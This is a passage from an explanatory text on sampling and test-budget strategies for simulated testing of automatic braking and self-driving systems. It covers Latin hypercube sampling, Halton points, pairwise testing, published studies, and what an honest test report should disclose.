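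Even proportional strata can make an estimate much more precise if each run returns a graded score. For the car whose margin shrinks steadily from 5 metres to zero, 100 independent uniform draws estimate the average margin with a standard error of about 14 centimetres. Taking one draw from each of 100 equal slices of the range reduces the standard error to 1.4 millimetres.

The number of strata multiplies with each added parameter, as the number of points in a grid does, but Latin hypercube sampling avoids this. For *n* tests, the tester cuts each parameter's range into *n* slices, uses every slice once, and matches the slices of different parameters at random. With four tests, for example, speed slices 1, 2, 3 and 4 might be matched with distance slices 3, 1, 4 and 2.

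Latin hypercube sampling guarantees an even spread for each parameter on its own. If a fault occupies a thousandth of one parameter's range, 1,000 Latin hypercube tests have at least a 75% chance of hitting it, compared with 63% for independent draws. But if the fault occurs only when each of four parameters is in a particular tenth of its range, a Latin hypercube is hardly better than independent draws.

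Halton points spread tests evenly across combinations as well, at least when there are only a few parameters, and they involve no randomness. To get the value of the first parameter, the tester writes the test's number in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after a point. Test 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 0.375 in decimal. The second parameter is calculated the same way in base 3, where 6 is written as 20 and becomes 0.02, or about 0.222 in decimal. In the braking example, test 6 would have a speed of about 29 km/h and a distance of about 29 metres.

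A tester can stop after any number of Halton points and still have a fairly even spread, whereas with a Latin hypercube they must choose the number of tests in advance. But Halton points work badly with many parameters. The tenth and eleventh parameters use bases 29 and 31, so in the first 28 tests their values rise together in a straight line. Shuffling the digits in a random but consistent way largely fixes this.

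Spreading tests evenly also changes what testers can conclude when they find no failures. The rule of three still holds for proportional stratified sampling, which is at least as likely as independent sampling to find a failure. It does not apply to plain Halton points, which would give the same result every time. Testers can estimate the error by shifting all the points by the same random amount, repeating this several times with new shifts, and comparing the results.

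### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing starts from a short list of values for each parameter. Pairwise testing, its simplest form, includes every pair of values from different parameters in at least one test. With four parameters and three values each, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Speed | Road | Light | Crossing the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
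| 1 | 20 km/h | dry | day | adult |
| 2 | 20 km/h | wet | dusk | child |
| 3 | 20 km/h | icy | night | cyclist |
| 4 | 40 km/h | dry | dusk | cyclist |
| 5 | 40 km/h | wet | night | adult |
| 6 | 40 km/h | icy | day | child |
| 7 | 60 km/h | dry | night | child |
| 8 | 60 km/h | wet | day | cyclist |
| 9 | 60 km/h | icy | dusk | adult |

There are six pairs of parameters with nine combinations each, or 54 pairs of values. Each test covers six of them, so nine tests is the minimum.

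If the car fails whenever a child crosses at night, test 7 will reveal it. Nine random tests would miss this fault 35% of the time. The advantage of pairwise testing nearly disappears if the fault depends on three settings at once, such as a child at night on an icy road. Nine pairwise tests cover a third of all such triples, and nine random ones cover about 29% on average. In this example, 27 tests are enough to cover every triple.

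The strength of a design is the number of parameters it covers together, so pairwise testing has a strength of 2. Klück and colleagues cite studies of servers and databases in which strengths of 4 to 6 were enough to reveal all the faults, but nobody had established the right strength for driving systems. High strengths require many tests when parameters have many values. Covering every combination of six parameters with ten values each takes at least a million tests.

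Combinatorial tests also miss faults that lie between the listed values. If the car fails only at speeds from 47 to 49 km/h and the table lists no speed in that range, the tests will not reveal the fault. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) proposes combining combinatorial designs with parameter sampling. For example, a tester could list speed ranges in the table and draw an exact speed at random from each range.

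### Evidence from braking systems and a junction

Klück and colleagues compared combinatorial testing with evolutionary search and random testing on two prototypes of an automatic braking system. All three methods used the same list of settings, with one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, and ran similar numbers of tests. Combinatorial testing at a strength of 3 found every type of failure on the researchers' list, but evolutionary search and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

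The researchers suggest that random testing may be enough early in development, when failures are common. They see search as a quick way to find failures during development, and combinatorial testing as perhaps the best choice for final assessment because of its coverage. Combinatorial testing is a sensible way to find different kinds of failure, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur on the road.

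A simulation study of a road junction, however, found no advantage in situation coverage, at least in the form tested. Situation coverage aims to try as many different kinds of situation as possible. Researchers planted faults in a self-driving car's software and compared tests chosen this way with random tests. The result fits an older finding by Hamlet and Taylor that spreading tests evenly over groups does little unless the groups separate failures from passes. The categories in Klück's study may have matched the faults better.

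Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, tested methods for measuring the safety benefit of a braking system. They started from 44 real rear-end crashes in Sweden and varied how long the driver looked away from the road (67 durations) and how hard the driver then braked (15 levels), which made 1,005 combinations per crash. They simulated every combination with and without the braking system, 88,440 simulations in all, so they had the correct answer to compare the methods against. The system prevented 84.5% of the simulated crashes.

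The researchers then checked how closely importance sampling and active sampling could get to that answer with fewer runs. Active sampling also uses a model fitted to earlier results to choose the next runs.

The most useful addition was a set of logical rules that let the researchers skip runs whose results they could work out. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds still stops in time, one who looks away for only one second and brakes equally hard should stop too. Adding such rules to active sampling cut the error by up to 90%. With independent runs, the same reduction would take 100 times as many simulations.

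Treating each original crash as its own stratum also helped both methods. The share of combinations that led to a collision without the braking system ranged from 0.04% for one original crash to 100% for another, so a sample that ignored these differences could easily be unbalanced. Once the researchers used the rules, the strata or both, plain importance sampling did as well as active sampling. A team that understands its system may therefore not need active sampling, which is more complicated.

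Running the tests in larger batches took less time on parallel computers but required more simulations for the same accuracy, because the method had fewer chances to learn between batches. In this study, 38.5% of the runs without the braking system ended in a crash, so the results don't show how well the methods would handle very rare failures.

### A budget of 10,000 simulations

Suppose a team has 10,000 simulations for the braking system, a graded score from every run, and little idea of the failure rate. It could divide them like this:

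1. **1,000 runs spread evenly over the allowed ranges.** The team uses Halton points and fits a surrogate model to the scores. With the four parameters of the braking example, 1,000 runs are plenty for a surface with squared terms and pairwise products.
2. **3,000 operational draws.** If none of them fails, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.
3. **4,000 runs of guided search.** The surrogate suggests where to start, and the team keeps looking for new kinds of failure after it finds the first one.
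4. **2,000 operational draws held back for after a fix.** If these all pass, they bound the failure rate of the repaired system at about 0.15%.

After a fix, the team should first rerun the tests that failed to check that the fix works. It should then test with new random settings, because the old ones may have influenced the fix. Making all the fixes before using the reserved draws is better than testing each fix separately. If the team ran 1,000 draws after each of two fixes and saw no failures, the 95% upper bound on the final version's failure rate would be about 0.3%, compared with about 0.15% if it ran all 2,000 on the final version.

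A team that already expects the search to find faults could run it first and save all 5,000 operational draws for the repaired system. If they all passed, the bound would be 0.06% instead of 0.15%. But if one failed, there would be no runs left to check another repair.

The random draws also protect against a bad surrogate, as they do when random and guided tests run in parallel. If the team also wants the search to help measure the failure rate, it has to draw some of the search tests from a known proposal distribution and weight them, as the Waymo researchers did.

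### When to change the split

The table gives rough splits for other situations. They are judgements, not the result of an optimisation:

| Situation | Operational draws | Even spread | Guided tests | Draws after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan above | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| About 1 run in 100 fails | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |
| About 1 run in a million fails, graded score | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
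| Rare failures, pass/fail only, no weaker versions to learn from | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

If 1 run in 100 fails, 2,000 operational draws will produce about 20 failures, enough to start debugging and to estimate the failure rate roughly. The team can repair the faults, draw another 2,000 and repeat this up to four times. Guided search becomes worthwhile once most rounds produce no failures.

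If the system fails once in a million uses, 3,000 tests drawn at random from real use would have only a 0.3% chance of including a failure. The team should keep about 1,000 of these random tests to catch a common fault it hadn't expected, and rely on the score for the rest of the budget. If a team has only pass/fail results and no weaker versions of the system to learn from, spreading tests evenly is a reasonable way to reach settings that seldom occur in real use.

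The time each test takes can matter more than any of this. If a simulation takes one second, 10,000 of them take less than three hours on one computer. The team could run 300,000 operational draws in three and a half days, and if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.001%. If each test takes an hour on a track, the budget might be 100 tests, and 100 operational draws without a failure would only lower the bound to 3%. Those tests are more useful for checking the simulator and repeating the worst cases that the search found.

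### What a test report should disclose

For each group of tests, evaluators should report the sampling distribution, including the ranges and the source of any traffic data. They should also report the number of runs, the software version tested and what counted as a failure. The same applies to evaluators who sample a chatbot's conversations.

Evaluators should report failures from the guided search under their own heading. Suppose the team had no failures in its 3,000 operational draws or its 1,000 evenly spread tests, and 60 in its 4,000 guided tests. Dividing 60 by the 8,000 runs gives 0.75%, which isn't the failure rate for any real or uniform distribution of settings. The team should report that the operational failure rate before any repairs was below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and describe the 60 failures by type, noting any that came from the same fault.

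Passing runs from the search don't count towards the bound either. Even if the search had found no failures, the team couldn't claim 8,000 clean random runs and a failure rate below 0.04%.

Evaluators also have to report their stopping rule, which is the plan for when to end the tests. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 runs. It has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random runs without a failure. If the team responds to each failure with a change that doesn't help and then starts a new set of 3,000 runs, the chance of at least one clean set in five attempts is about 23%. A reader who saw only the clean set would be far too confident in the system, so the team should report the failed sets too.
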